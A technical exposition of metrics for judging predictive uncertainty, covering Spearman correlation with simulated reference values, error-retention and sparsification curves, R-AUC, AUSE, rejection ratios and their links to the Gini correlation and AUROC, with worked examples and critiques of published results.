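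$$p_{ij} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{u_i}{u_j}\right).$$

The rank of an error is 1 plus the number of other errors that are smaller. Its expected value is therefore 1 plus the sum of the pairwise probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i] = 1 + \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{u_i}{u_j}\right).$$

For a fixed list of uncertainties without ties, Spearman's coefficient depends linearly on the error ranks, so its expected value follows exactly:

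$$\mathbb{E}[\rho] = \frac{12}{N(N^2-1)}\sum_i\left(R_i - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)\mathbb{E}[r_i],$$

where $R_i$ is the uncertainty rank of case $i$.

Suppose three predictions have uncertainties of 1, 2 and 4. The least uncertain has a larger error than the middle one with probability 0.295 and than the most uncertain one with probability 0.156, so its expected rank is $1 + 0.295 + 0.156 = 1.45$. By the same method, the other expected ranks are 2 and 2.55. The factor in front of the sum is $12/24 = 0.5$, so the expected coefficient is $0.5 \times (2.55 - 1.45) = 0.55$, even though the uncertainties are exactly right and the largest is four times the smallest.

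The true standard deviations have the highest expected coefficient of any score computed without using the errors. This is because a case's expected error rank rises with its true standard deviation, and the sum in the formula is largest when the uncertainty ranks rise in the same order. A particular test set can still produce a higher value by chance.

Only the ratios between uncertainties enter the formula, so the expected coefficient depends on how widely they are spread.

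| Correct uncertainties, spread evenly | Expected coefficient, many cases |
|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.31 |
| From 1 to 10 | 0.50 |
| From 0 to 10 | 0.61 |

Rasmussen and colleagues found much the same by simulation. When they drew one normally distributed error for each of many finely spaced uncertainties over a wide range, the coefficient was 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when they kept only uncertainties between 0.5 and 1.5, which is closer to the range they saw in chemical data.

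### Comparing a model with its own reference value

Without a reference value, researchers have interpreted similar coefficients in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues give two examples from chemistry. Tynes and colleagues took values between 0.2 and 0.65 as a sign that their uncertainty was a useful proxy for error, while Greenman and colleagues obtained 0.52 and warned against assuming that ranking predictions by uncertainty closely approximates ranking them by error.

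Rasmussen and colleagues propose simulating the coefficient to expect if the model's stated uncertainties are correct. For each test case, they draw an error from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the stated uncertainty, and then compute the coefficient for the whole set. Repeating this about 1,000 times gives a mean and a standard deviation for the coefficient. The pairwise formula gives the same mean without simulation, but the simulation also shows how much the coefficient varies by chance.

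The experiment used nine random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and took the spread between the trees' predictions as the uncertainty. The forests predicted Crippen logP, a calculated measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. Their training sets ranged from 100 to 150,000 molecules, and the test set had 5,000. The observed Spearman coefficients were between 0.10 and 0.14, typically 0.11. The simulated values were between 0.18 and 0.21, typically 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

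The forests' coefficients therefore fell short of the highest value to expect, but by much less than they fell short of 1. The forests' stated uncertainties varied too much, since the actual errors grew only 0.55 to 0.69 times as fast as the uncertainties did. The uncertainties were still useful. For the forest with the most training data, which had a Spearman coefficient of 0.14, the root-mean-square error in the most uncertain group of 250 molecules was about twice that in the least uncertain group.

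A gap between the observed and simulated values can come from badly scaled uncertainties rather than a poor ranking, because the simulation assumes the stated uncertainties are correct. Rasmussen and colleagues also trained a neural network on 145,000 molecules and scored each test molecule by its distance to the nearest training molecules in one of the network's internal representations. They fitted a linear formula to turn these distances into variances. The observed coefficient was 0.23, but the simulated one was only 0.13, because the formula gave the uncertainties too narrow a range. A more flexible linear formula raised the simulated value to 0.24. The observed value stayed at 0.23 because the new formula improved the relative sizes of the uncertainties without changing the order of the molecules.

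For the same reason, a model that comes closer to its own simulated reference does not necessarily rank errors better. On the ionization energies of metal complexes, the epistemic uncertainty from an evidential network had a coefficient of 0.41, while its reference was 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A distance score from an ordinary network, which was about equally accurate, had a coefficient of 0.22, while its reference was 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The distance score was closer to its reference but had the lower coefficient. The main problem with the evidential uncertainty was that its largest values were far too large. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that it could still be the better choice for someone who wants a set of predictions with low errors.

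A coefficient near zero can also hide useful information in part of the ranking. For a network trained on only 10,000 molecules, the distance scores had coefficients of −0.04 and −0.02, depending on which internal representation supplied the distances. These scores could not identify reliable predictions, but Rasmussen and colleagues found that predictions with the very highest uncertainties had a greater risk of large errors.

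### How much the reference depends on normal errors

Pernot recommends finding a 95% interval for the observed coefficient by bootstrapping, which recomputes it on many random resamples of the test cases. A model passes if the simulated reference lies inside that interval. The reference also depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution. If that shape is unknown, Pernot recommends simulating the reference at least twice, for example with normal errors and with errors from a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation. If the two references differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, Pernot rules out the statistic for validation. Pernot rules out the correlation between absolute errors and uncertainties for this reason, and also advises against using it alone to compare models.

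Heavier tails lower the reference because an error then depends less on its stated standard deviation and more on chance, but the effect is moderate. For uncertainties spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, replacing normal errors with Pernot's Student-t distribution lowers the expected coefficient from 0.31 to about 0.29. That difference matters in a formal test with thousands of cases, but it couldn't explain the random forests' results. Even with three degrees of freedom, which gives very heavy tails, their typical reference would fall from 0.19 to about 0.16, still well above the observed 0.11.

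Pernot's advice against comparing models by this coefficient alone applies most strongly when their test sets or errors differ. If two uncertainty scores accompany the same predictions on the same cases, as with models A and B, the score with the higher coefficient does follow the order of the errors more closely. Readers still need the reference value to judge whether either score is good.

### The same model can score 0.05 or 0.65

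Rasmussen and colleagues show that the Spearman coefficient can depend strongly on the choice of test cases, using an example based on Amini and colleagues' work on evidential regression. They trained a model on 50,000 points from the curve $y = x^3$, with noise of standard deviation 3 and $x$ between −4 and 4. The coefficient was 0.05 on 1,000 test points from the same range and 0.65 on 1,000 points with $x$ between −6 and 6. A third of the points in the wider set lay outside the training range, where both the errors and the uncertainties were much larger.

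The coefficient of 0.05 is less of a failure than it looks, because the noise has the same standard deviation throughout the training range. Once the model has learned the curve well, its expected error hardly varies there, which leaves little to rank. The model's predicted uncertainties implied a coefficient of 0.27 because they were too large near the edges of the range. On the wider test set, the simulated and observed coefficients were both 0.65.

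Coefficients from different test sets are therefore not comparable. Many chemistry studies test their models on a random part of the same data set they train on, and Rasmussen and colleagues point out that the expected error may then vary little from case to case. A low coefficient is normal on such a test set. Adding unusual molecules can raise the coefficient without any change to the model. Whether to add them depends on whether the model will be used on such molecules.

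### A case against Spearman correlation

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, advise against using Spearman correlation to evaluate uncertainty. On each of four simulated data sets, they trained a deep ensemble of five networks and an energy-based model, a network that scores how well each possible answer fits an input. They also computed every statistic for the true distribution that generated each data set. With 1,000 test cases per data set, all twelve Spearman coefficients were between −0.042 and 0.044. In a separate experiment, the coefficient approached zero as the test set grew.

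These figures conflict with the pairwise formula for at least one of the data sets. In that data set, $x$ was uniform between −1 and 1, and the labels were $\cos(1.5\pi x)$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $0.4\,|\cos(1.5\pi x)|$. The true standard deviation varies a lot, from 0 to 0.4, so it should rank the errors fairly well, but Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.028 for the true distribution.

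The noise curve has three identical humps, each symmetrical about its peak, so half a hump contains the full range of standard deviations in the right proportions. To repeat the calculation, we can take the standard deviations at ten evenly spaced positions along half a hump, listed below, and use the formula to find their expected error ranks.

| Uncertainty rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
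|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.153 | 0.209 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.341 | 0.370 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Expected error rank | 1.79 | 3.44 | 4.55 | 5.35 | 5.93 | 6.35 | 6.66 | 6.87 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

The expected coefficient for these ten cases is 0.535, and it approaches about 0.54 as more positions are added. With 1,000 cases, chance moves the coefficient by only about 0.03, so chance cannot explain a value as low as 0.028. For randomly drawn test points, the expected coefficient rises slightly with the number of cases, from just under 0.5 with eight to 0.54 with many, so a larger test set should not lower it.

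Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues attribute the fall to zero to the many points near $x = 0$ that have similar uncertainties but very different errors. Such points do lower the coefficient. In the table, the four highest standard deviations have almost the same expected error rank. But the value of 0.54 already includes this effect. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty Estimation for Adaptable and Reliable Robotic Vision*, Kristoffersson Lind (2026) repeats the figures, calls them "seemingly random" and adds that small differences in error can cause large differences in rank when the data are dense. In a set ten times as large, a small difference in error does move a case about ten times as many places, but there are also ten times as many places in total, so the effect on the correlation stays about the same.

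In the data set with two possible answers for each input, the labels were $0.5 + \cos(2\pi x)$ or $0.5 - \cos(2\pi x)$ with equal probability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ensemble can't represent two separate answers, so its best prediction is about 0.5, halfway between them. The absolute error is then close to $|\cos(2\pi x)|$, and so is the standard deviation that the ensemble should learn. Ranking the inputs by either quantity should give nearly the same order, so the Spearman coefficient should be close to 1. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues report −0.042. But the ranking statistic they prefer, an area between retention curves, was 0.007 for the same ensemble, where 0 is perfect.

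The most likely explanation is a programming error, though this is a guess. The article's page at Linköping University doesn't link to any code, and the Lund University record of the article by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues doesn't list a correction. A poster by Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues repeats the claim that Spearman correlation converges to zero.

An easy programming mistake would produce such figures. Many libraries have a function that sorts the cases by score and returns the case at each place in the order, not the rank of each case. If someone correlates this function's outputs for errors and uncertainties, the result depends on the order of the cases in the file. Averaged over all possible file orders, it equals $(M-1)/(N-1)$, where $M$ is the number of cases that hold the same place in both rankings. Model A has only one such case, so the average result would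 be 0 instead of 0.76. In a large test set with an imperfect ranking, very few cases hold exactly the same place, so the result is close to zero however well the scores track the errors.

Another reported figure fits this guess. In the data set with constant noise, the true standard deviation is 0.1 everywhere, so all the uncertainties tie and the coefficient is undefined, but Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues report 0.008. A sorting function would still return identical values in some order, and correlating that order with the order of the errors would give a small number like this one.

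### Which of their arguments survive

Their advice to drop Spearman correlation loses its main support, and so does their finding that it is the least stable of the four statistics they tested. Several of their other points do not depend on the Spearman figures. When noise is the same everywhere, no ranking statistic can distinguish correct uncertainty estimates from useless ones. Even the true distribution does not rank errors perfectly.

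The data set with two answers also shows that a model can rank its errors almost perfectly while getting the distribution of the answers wrong. The ensemble accurately estimated how far off its predictions would be, but it placed them where almost no true values lay. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car. If the car is heading for a wall, it has to steer left or right, and a model that averages the two will hit the wall, however accurate its uncertainty. If the car is following a road in poor visibility, it may do best to keep straight and report that it is uncertain. A ranking statistic suits the case of poor visibility, but the case of the wall requires a test of the whole distribution.

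They recommend replacing Spearman correlation with the area statistic, while *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) recommends the opposite, because a more accurate model can get a smaller area even if its uncertainty is no more closely related to its errors. This objection is sound when the area is measured in the units of the error. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues avoid much of the problem by dividing each curve by the model's overall mean absolute error, so halving every error leaves the area unchanged.

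## Error-retention curves and the area under them

An error-retention curve shows how much error remains when someone relies only on a model's least uncertain predictions. Unlike Spearman correlation, it takes the size of each error into account. Researchers usually summarise the curve by an area, such as the one that Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues recommend in place of Spearman correlation. Researchers use several areas with similar names, which can give very different values for the same uncertainty scores.

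### Building the curve

To draw the curve, we sort the $N$ test cases by uncertainty and keep the $k$ least uncertain. The error plotted at $k$ depends on how we treat the rejected cases.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) replaces each rejected prediction with the true value, so that its error becomes zero, and then averages the errors over all $N$ cases. This simulates a person checking the most uncertain predictions and correcting them perfectly. Shifts is a benchmark for weather forecasting, machine translation and vehicle motion prediction. Its test sets mix cases that resemble the training data with cases that do not, such as weather in snowy and polar climates absent from the training data.

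Other researchers drop the rejected cases and average over the $k$ that remain. The result is called a sparsification curve in computer vision and usually a confidence curve in chemistry. Replacing the rejected cases instead of dropping them always multiplies the average by $k/N$.

The curves for the ten test cases are shown below. The oracle is a hypothetical score that ranks the predictions exactly by their true errors.

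| Cases kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, replacement | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Model B, replacement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Oracle, replacement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Model A, dropping | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5 | 10 |
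| Model B, dropping | – | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 13 | 11.7 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 10 |
| Oracle, dropping | – | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 10 |

Malinin and colleagues call the area under the replacement curve R-AUC, and lower values are better. The trapezoid rule adds the nine inner values and half of each end value, then multiplies the sum by the step of 0.1. For model A this gives $(18.5+5)\times 0.1 = 2.35$. Model B's area is 4.55 and the oracle's is 2.15. If the uncertainties were unrelated to the errors, the curve would on average be a straight line from 0 to 10, with an area of 5.00.

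The rejection ratio places a model between random ordering and the oracle:

$$\text{rejection ratio} = \frac{\text{random area}-\text{model's area}}{\text{random area}-\text{oracle's area}}.$$

This ratio is 1 for the oracle ordering, 0 for a random ordering and negative for an ordering worse than random. Model A scores $2.65/2.85 = 0.93$ and model B scores $0.45/2.85 = 0.16$, although model B had the higher Spearman correlation, at 0.82 compared with 0.76 for model A.

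### Why the order reverses

Let $e_i$ be the absolute error of case $i$ and $R_i$ its uncertainty rank. The case enters the average once the researcher keeps $R_i$ cases, and it stays in from then on. The trapezoid rule therefore counts its error $N-R_i+\tfrac12$ times, since the last point gets half weight. The area is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i e_i\left(N-R_i+\tfrac12\right).$$

The random area is half the mean error. Subtracting the model's area from it leaves

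$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i e_i\left(R_i-\frac{N+1}{2}\right)=\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{cov}(e,R),$$

because $(N+1)/2$ is the average rank. The oracle's gain has the same form, but with the rank of the error in place of the rank of the uncertainty. The factor $1/N$ cancels, so

$$\text{rejection ratio}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\text{error},\ \text{rank of uncertainty})}{\operatorname{cov}(\text{error},\ \text{rank of error})}.$$

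If we replace the errors in this formula with their ranks, the denominator becomes the variance of the ranks and the ratio becomes Spearman's coefficient. The rejection ratio differs from Spearman's coefficient only in that it uses the errors themselves.

Each case contributes its error multiplied by the amount by which its uncertainty rank exceeds the middle rank, 5.5. In model A, the case with an error of 55 has rank 10 and contributes $55\times4.5=247.5$ to a total of 265. In model B, it has rank 5, just below the middle, so it contributes $-27.5$. The other nine cases raise model B's total to only 45, while the oracle's total is 285.

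Changing the error of 55 to 10 confirms this. Every error then equals its own rank, and the rejection ratios become 0.76 and 0.82, equal to the Spearman coefficients. The models tie if the largest error is 11, and model A scores higher if it is above 11. Tolloso and colleagues likewise say that a related area metric penalises a badly ranked large error more than Spearman correlation does.

Economists already knew this ratio as the Gini correlation, the name used in *LP Approach to Statistical Modeling* (2014), which cites Schechtman and Yitzhaki's 1987 work. *KNN and K-means in Gini Prametric Spaces* (2025) describes the covariance between one variable's values and another's ranks as a compromise between the ordinary covariance and Spearman's version.

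In economics, a Lorenz curve shows what share of all wealth the poorest 10%, 20% and so on own. Dividing the oracle's replacement curve by the mean error gives the Lorenz curve of the errors. Sorting by uncertainty instead of by error gives a concentration curve, which *On the definition of a concentration function relevant to the ROC curve* (2020) presents as a generalisation of the Lorenz curve. The Gini index is twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal, which for the ten errors is $1-2\times0.215=0.57$.

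### Accuracy and ranking in one number

The Gini index helps to show what goes into R-AUC. If $\bar e$ is the mean absolute error, $r$ the rejection ratio and $G$ the Gini index of the errors, then

$$\text{R-AUC}=\frac{\bar e}{2}\,(1-rG).$$

For model A this is $5\times(1-0.93\times0.57)=2.35$, as before. Halving every error halves the area without changing the ranking. If the errors are all about the same size, $G$ is close to 0 and the area is about half the mean error, whatever the uncertainty scores. For normal errors with the same spread everywhere, $G$ is about 0.41, so even an oracle would reduce the area by only 41%.

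Malinin and colleagues themselves note that retention curves can be more sensitive to predictive performance than to the quality of the uncertainty, particularly where most errors have similar magnitudes. They add that in regression, noise in the true values dominates the part of the curve where few predictions remain. They still want a single measure that covers both accuracy on unfamiliar data and the quality of the uncertainty, because they consider the two equally important. Combining them is sensible for a leaderboard, but it makes R-AUC a poor measure of uncertainty alone.

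In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict their main model's error on the Shifts vehicle task and used its output as the uncertainty score. The area under the error-retention curve was 0.232, compared with 0.190 for the oracle and 0.536 for random ordering, which gives a rejection ratio of 0.88. A score based on the main model's confidence in its predicted paths had an area of 0.440 on the same predictions, which gives a ratio of 0.28.

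An earlier model on the leaderboard also used a network trained to predict errors, and its area was 0.455, nearly twice the newer model's 0.232. But its mean error was also higher, at 1.850 compared with 1.072. With random ordering, the areas would have been 0.925 and 0.536. The error-predicting networks reduced these to 49% and 43% of their values, so most of the gap between the two models' areas came from the newer model's better accuracy.

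These figures also show why the convention needs checking. Wiederer and colleagues write that they discard the most uncertain samples, which would give a random ordering an area equal to the mean error of 1.072. They report 0.536, exactly half of that, which is the area expected if the samples are replaced rather than discarded.

The rejection ratio doesn't depend on the overall scale of the errors, because multiplying every error by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally. It does depend on how the errors are distributed, so ratios from different test sets are still hard to compare. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026), which reconstructs density and temperature fields from images, likewise uses a normalised area to compare rankings across conditions and reports the raw area only for reference.

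### The F1-retention curve

To deal with errors of similar size, Malinin and colleagues proposed a curve based on whether each prediction is acceptable. The researcher first fixes an error threshold, such as one degree for a temperature forecast, and calls every prediction within it acceptable. The uncertainty scores then serve to classify the predictions: the $k$ least uncertain count as acceptable and the rest do not. Precision $P$ is the share of those $k$ predictions that really are acceptable. Recall $R$ is the share of all acceptable predictions that are among the $k$. Their combination,

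$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

is high only if both are high. Plotting it against the fraction kept gives the F1-retention curve, for which a larger area is better.

Suppose errors up to 5 are acceptable in the ten-case example. Model A's five least uncertain predictions have errors of 2, 4, 6, 1 and 3, so four are acceptable. Precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 0.8. Averaging $F_1$ over all ten values of $k$ gives 0.66 for model A, 0.72 for model B and 0.74 for the oracle. Model B is ahead again because the error of 55 now counts only as one of five unacceptable predictions.

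The F1 area avoids one problem of R-AUC but requires choosing a threshold. It still depends on accuracy, because a better model has more acceptable predictions to begin with.

### Sorting out the names

Most of the other areas come from the dropping convention.

| Name | Convention | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-AUC | Replacement | Area under the error curve | Lower |
| AUSE (area under the sparsification error) | Dropping | Area between the model's curve and the oracle's | Lower |
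| AUCO (area under the confidence-oracle error) | Dropping | Sum of the same gaps, usually over percentiles | Lower |
| AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) | Dropping | Area under the error curve, usually for right-or-wrong predictions | Lower |
| AUGRC (generalised risk-coverage area) | Replacement | Area under the curve for right-or-wrong predictions | Lower |
| AUARC (accuracy-rejection area) | Dropping | Area under the accuracy curve | Higher |
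| Prediction rejection ratio (PRR) | Usually dropping | Gain over random ordering, divided by the oracle's gain | Higher |

AUSE remains the usual choice in computer vision. *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026), a paper on estimating how each pixel moves between two images, calls it the canonical quality measure. The average gap to the oracle is 0.63 for model A and 3.60 for model B. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues wrote what was, to their knowledge, the first formal definition of AUSE. They divide the gap by the overall mean absolute error, which gives 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B.

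Many authors do not divide, and some change other details. *EviDep* (2026), which estimates depression severity with an evidential model, stops the curve at 80% rejection. *ImmuVis* (2026), on tissue images, uses root-mean-square error and, as a check, also gives a version with mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers. An AUSE value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

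Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues object that AUSE has no clear upper bound and so cannot show how good a model is. Random ordering still provides a useful reference point. In their normalised version, the random curve has an average height of 1, so random ordering scores 1 minus the oracle's area, and this score can never exceed 1. On their test data with a gap in the training range, an energy-based model scored 1.39, which means it ordered its errors worse than chance would have. They found this puzzling because the model's predicted distribution looked much like that of an ensemble that scored 0.60, and they questioned how stable AUSE is when models differ only slightly.

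*Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (2019) introduces AUCO for chemistry and acknowledges that it is the same idea as AUSE. The paper explains that confidence curves from different models are not directly comparable, because each depends on its model's errors as well as its uncertainties. It argues that subtracting the oracle's curve makes the comparison fair, but this solves only part of the problem, since halving every error still halves the gap between the two curves.

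The paper also proposes two simpler statistics. The error drop is the error on the whole test set divided by the error on the most confident group. With single cases as groups, it is 5 for model A and 10 for model B, because B's most confident prediction is also its most accurate. The decrease ratio is the share of steps at which removing the most uncertain remaining cases does not increase the error. It is 7/9 for model A and only 4/9 for model B, because removing the cases that B ranks as more uncertain than the case with an error of 55 raises the average error.

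### How much the convention matters

Dropping gives more weight than replacement does to mistakes among the most confident predictions. The error of the least uncertain case enters every average and is the only error in the first. For ten cases, its total weight is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{10}=2.93$ times the average weight with dropping and 1.9 times with replacement. For 1,000 cases, the figures are about 7.5 and 2.

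This also changes the rejection ratio. The table gives three versions for the same ten cases, and the two based on dropping cases use simple averages.

| Version of the rejection ratio | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, whole curve | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Dropping, whole curve | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Dropping, only up to 50% rejection | 0.96 | −0.20 |

Model B benefits when predictions are dropped over the whole curve because its four most confident predictions are very accurate. If the curve stops at 50% rejection, those four are never averaged on their own, and every average includes the error of 55. The scores and errors are the same in all three rows, so rejection ratios from different publications may not be comparable.

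### Right-or-wrong predictions

In classification, each error is 0 or 1 and the mean error is the error rate. In selective classification, where a model may decline to answer, coverage is the share of predictions kept and selective risk is their error rate. The definitions in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also allow other losses. With absolute error as the loss, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the area under a confidence curve.

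*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that a single mistake made with high confidence affects AURC too much. Suppose two of ten predictions are wrong. One score ranks them as the most and the least certain, and another ranks them fifth and sixth. Both scores separate right from wrong predictions no better than chance, but AURC is 0.30 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

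The paper's replacement, AUGRC, uses the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, AUGRC is the same as R-AUC, because a rejected mistake counts as zero and the average covers all cases. It is 0.10 for both scores in the example. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use, since someone who will act on only the few most certain predictions has good reason to care if the most certain one is wrong.

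AUGRC also has a simple relation to AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. If the accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

Random ordering has an AUROC of 0.5 and the oracle has an AUROC of 1. Substituting these values into the formula gives a rejection ratio of $2\times\text{AUROC}-1$. Accuracy cancels, so with replacement the rejection ratio for right-or-wrong predictions contains the same information as AUROC.

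*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on automated diagnosis of rare diseases, concludes that AUGRC must rank two uncertainty scores for the same predictions in the same order as AUROC, so it cannot serve as an independent check. The formula held to within 0.00001 on the paper's own results.

Pooling predictions across data splits can also change these areas. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained and tested its classifier on five different splits of the data. It warns that the AURC of the pooled test predictions can differ appreciably from the mean of the five separate AURCs. The confidences were rescaled separately for each split, so pooling mixes scores on different scales.

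### Use with language models

Research on language models uses both the areas and the rejection ratio. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses AURC, and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes AUARC. The rejection ratio is useful for open questions, whose answers are often neither simply right nor wrong. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) notes that, unlike AUROC, it works with continuous quality scores, such as automatic ratings of a translation. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) made it the main measure because its normalisation reduces the effect of a large imbalance between right and wrong answers.

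*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), for example, tracks the mean quality of the remaining answers instead of their error, so a good uncertainty score makes the curve rise as more answers are rejected. It subtracts the random area from both the model's area and the oracle's. Using quality doesn't affect the ratio, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

There is less agreement on how far along the curve to measure. *ReDAct* (2026), on agents that pass difficult steps to a larger model, stops at 50% rejection so that excessive rejection does not inflate the quality figures. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) does the same. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* also stops there, because few users could accept rejecting more than half of all answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses only the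 first 10% of the curve on one set of recordings and the first 30% on another, to match the share of hallucinations in each. All these choices are defensible, but model B's three values show how much the choice can affect the result.

*Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same name for a different formula, which divides the model's area by the oracle's without subtracting the random area. If two of ten answers are wrong, a random ordering scores about 0.83 under this formula instead of 0. The paper also notes that its ratio can be negative. That is impossible for two areas under curves of non-negative quality, so its calculations may have subtracted the random area after all.

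### Does the area match a decision?

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether common measures rank models by their value to a decision-maker. In one of their regression problems, the user either accepts a prediction and incurs its squared error as a loss, or declines it and incurs a fixed loss $\lambda$. The best policy is to decline whenever the stated variance exceeds $\lambda$. The loss on each case then does not depend on the other cases, but the case's effect on R-AUC depends on how its uncertainty ranks among theirs. Schneider and colleagues prove that, as a result, no weighting of different values of $\lambda$ makes R-AUC agree with the user's expected loss in general.

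This is a strong result for users who face a fixed penalty for declining. A reviewer who has time for only a fixed number of cases faces a different problem, because checking one case means leaving another unchecked. Each point on the replacement curve is the mean error that remains after the reviewer corrects every error in a given share of the cases. R-AUC therefore equals this reviewer's average remaining error if every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

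The area weights every review share equally, but hardly anyone is as likely to review 90% of cases as 5%. If the share is known, the height of the curve at the corresponding point is more informative than the area. Malinin and colleagues therefore also report $F_1$ at 95% retention, assuming that users will reject at most 5% of inputs. The area and the height at a chosen point can rank two scores differently. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports a test in which one score did better over the whole curve and the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, though neither difference was statistically clear.

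### The objection to the oracle

None of these areas measures calibration, because they depend only on the order of the uncertainties. Authors sometimes overlook this. *A Stochastic Approach to Terrain Maps for Safe Lunar Landing* (2025) describes AUSE as a measure of calibration. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) describes it as surprising that a poorly calibrated random forest had the steepest confidence curve. The title of *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), on ensemble forecasts of river flow, describes the same combination of good ranking and poor calibration.

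Pernot's more basic objection to judging standard deviations by their distance from the oracle is that even correct ones cannot predict the size of each error. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found that the distribution that had generated the data had a normalised AUSE of 0.23 when the noise varied and 0.59 when it was constant.

The covariance formula gives the rejection ratio to expect from correct uncertainties. For normal errors, replacement and many test cases, it is

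$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|u-u'|}{2\left(\mathbb{E}\sqrt{u^2+u'^2}-\mathbb{E}\,u\right)},$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are two uncertainties picked at random from the test set. The numerator measures how much the uncertainties differ, and the denominator how much the absolute errors differ. Uncertainties spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 give an expected ratio of 0.38, and a spread from 0 to 10 gives 0.63. Both are a little above the corresponding Spearman values and far below 1.

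### The probabilistic reference

Pernot proposes comparing the confidence curve with the curve we would expect if the uncertainties were correct. As in the simulation for Spearman correlation, the researcher draws an artificial error for each test case from its stated uncertainty. These errors and the original uncertainties give a new confidence curve. Repeating this about 500 times gives an average curve, called the probabilistic reference, and a band that contains 95% of the simulated curves.

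The reference depends on the size of the uncertainties, so comparing the confidence curve with it can reveal bad calibration that the curve alone cannot. If the model's curve lies below the reference throughout, the uncertainties are too large for the actual errors, and if it lies above throughout, they are too small. A curve that lies partly above and partly below the band shows that the uncertainties are wrong at some levels, but not whether they are right on average. To test that, Pernot recommends dividing each error by its uncertainty and checking that the results have a variance of about 1.

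A squared error has an expected value of $u^2$ whatever the shape of the error distribution, so the average reference curve for root-mean-square error hardly depends on that shape. The mean absolute error does depend on it, and is about $0.80u$ for normal errors but $0.71u$ for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. With absolute errors, correct uncertainties could therefore look wrong just because the simulation assumed the wrong shape. Even with root-mean-square error, the width of the band still varies with the shape.

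Dividing the curve by the error on the whole test set also makes it insensitive to the shape, but this removes the scale of the errors, so the comparison can no longer test calibration.

Pernot reduces the comparison to a single number by adding up the absolute gaps between the model's curve and the reference at each percentage from 0 to 99. The uncertainties fail the test if this distance exceeds a limit, set so that 95% of the simulated curves have a smaller distance. On 2,040 random-forest predictions about the diffusion of impurities in materials, the distance was 9.5, well above the limit of 1.1. The uncertainties were on average about $\sqrt2$ times too large. After Palmer and colleagues recalibrated them, the distance was 1.5 and the limit was 0.91. The recalibrated uncertainties still failed, mainly because the smaller ones were wrong.

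The comparison with the oracle did not show this improvement. Recalibration changed the order of only the smaller uncertainties, and the confidence curve got no closer to the oracle. Pernot also tried dividing all the original uncertainties by $\sqrt2$. This cannot change the confidence curve or the area between it and the oracle, but the distance from the new reference was 0.77, just inside the limit of 0.83. Pernot notes that such a simple correction would not have worked on the other data sets in the study.

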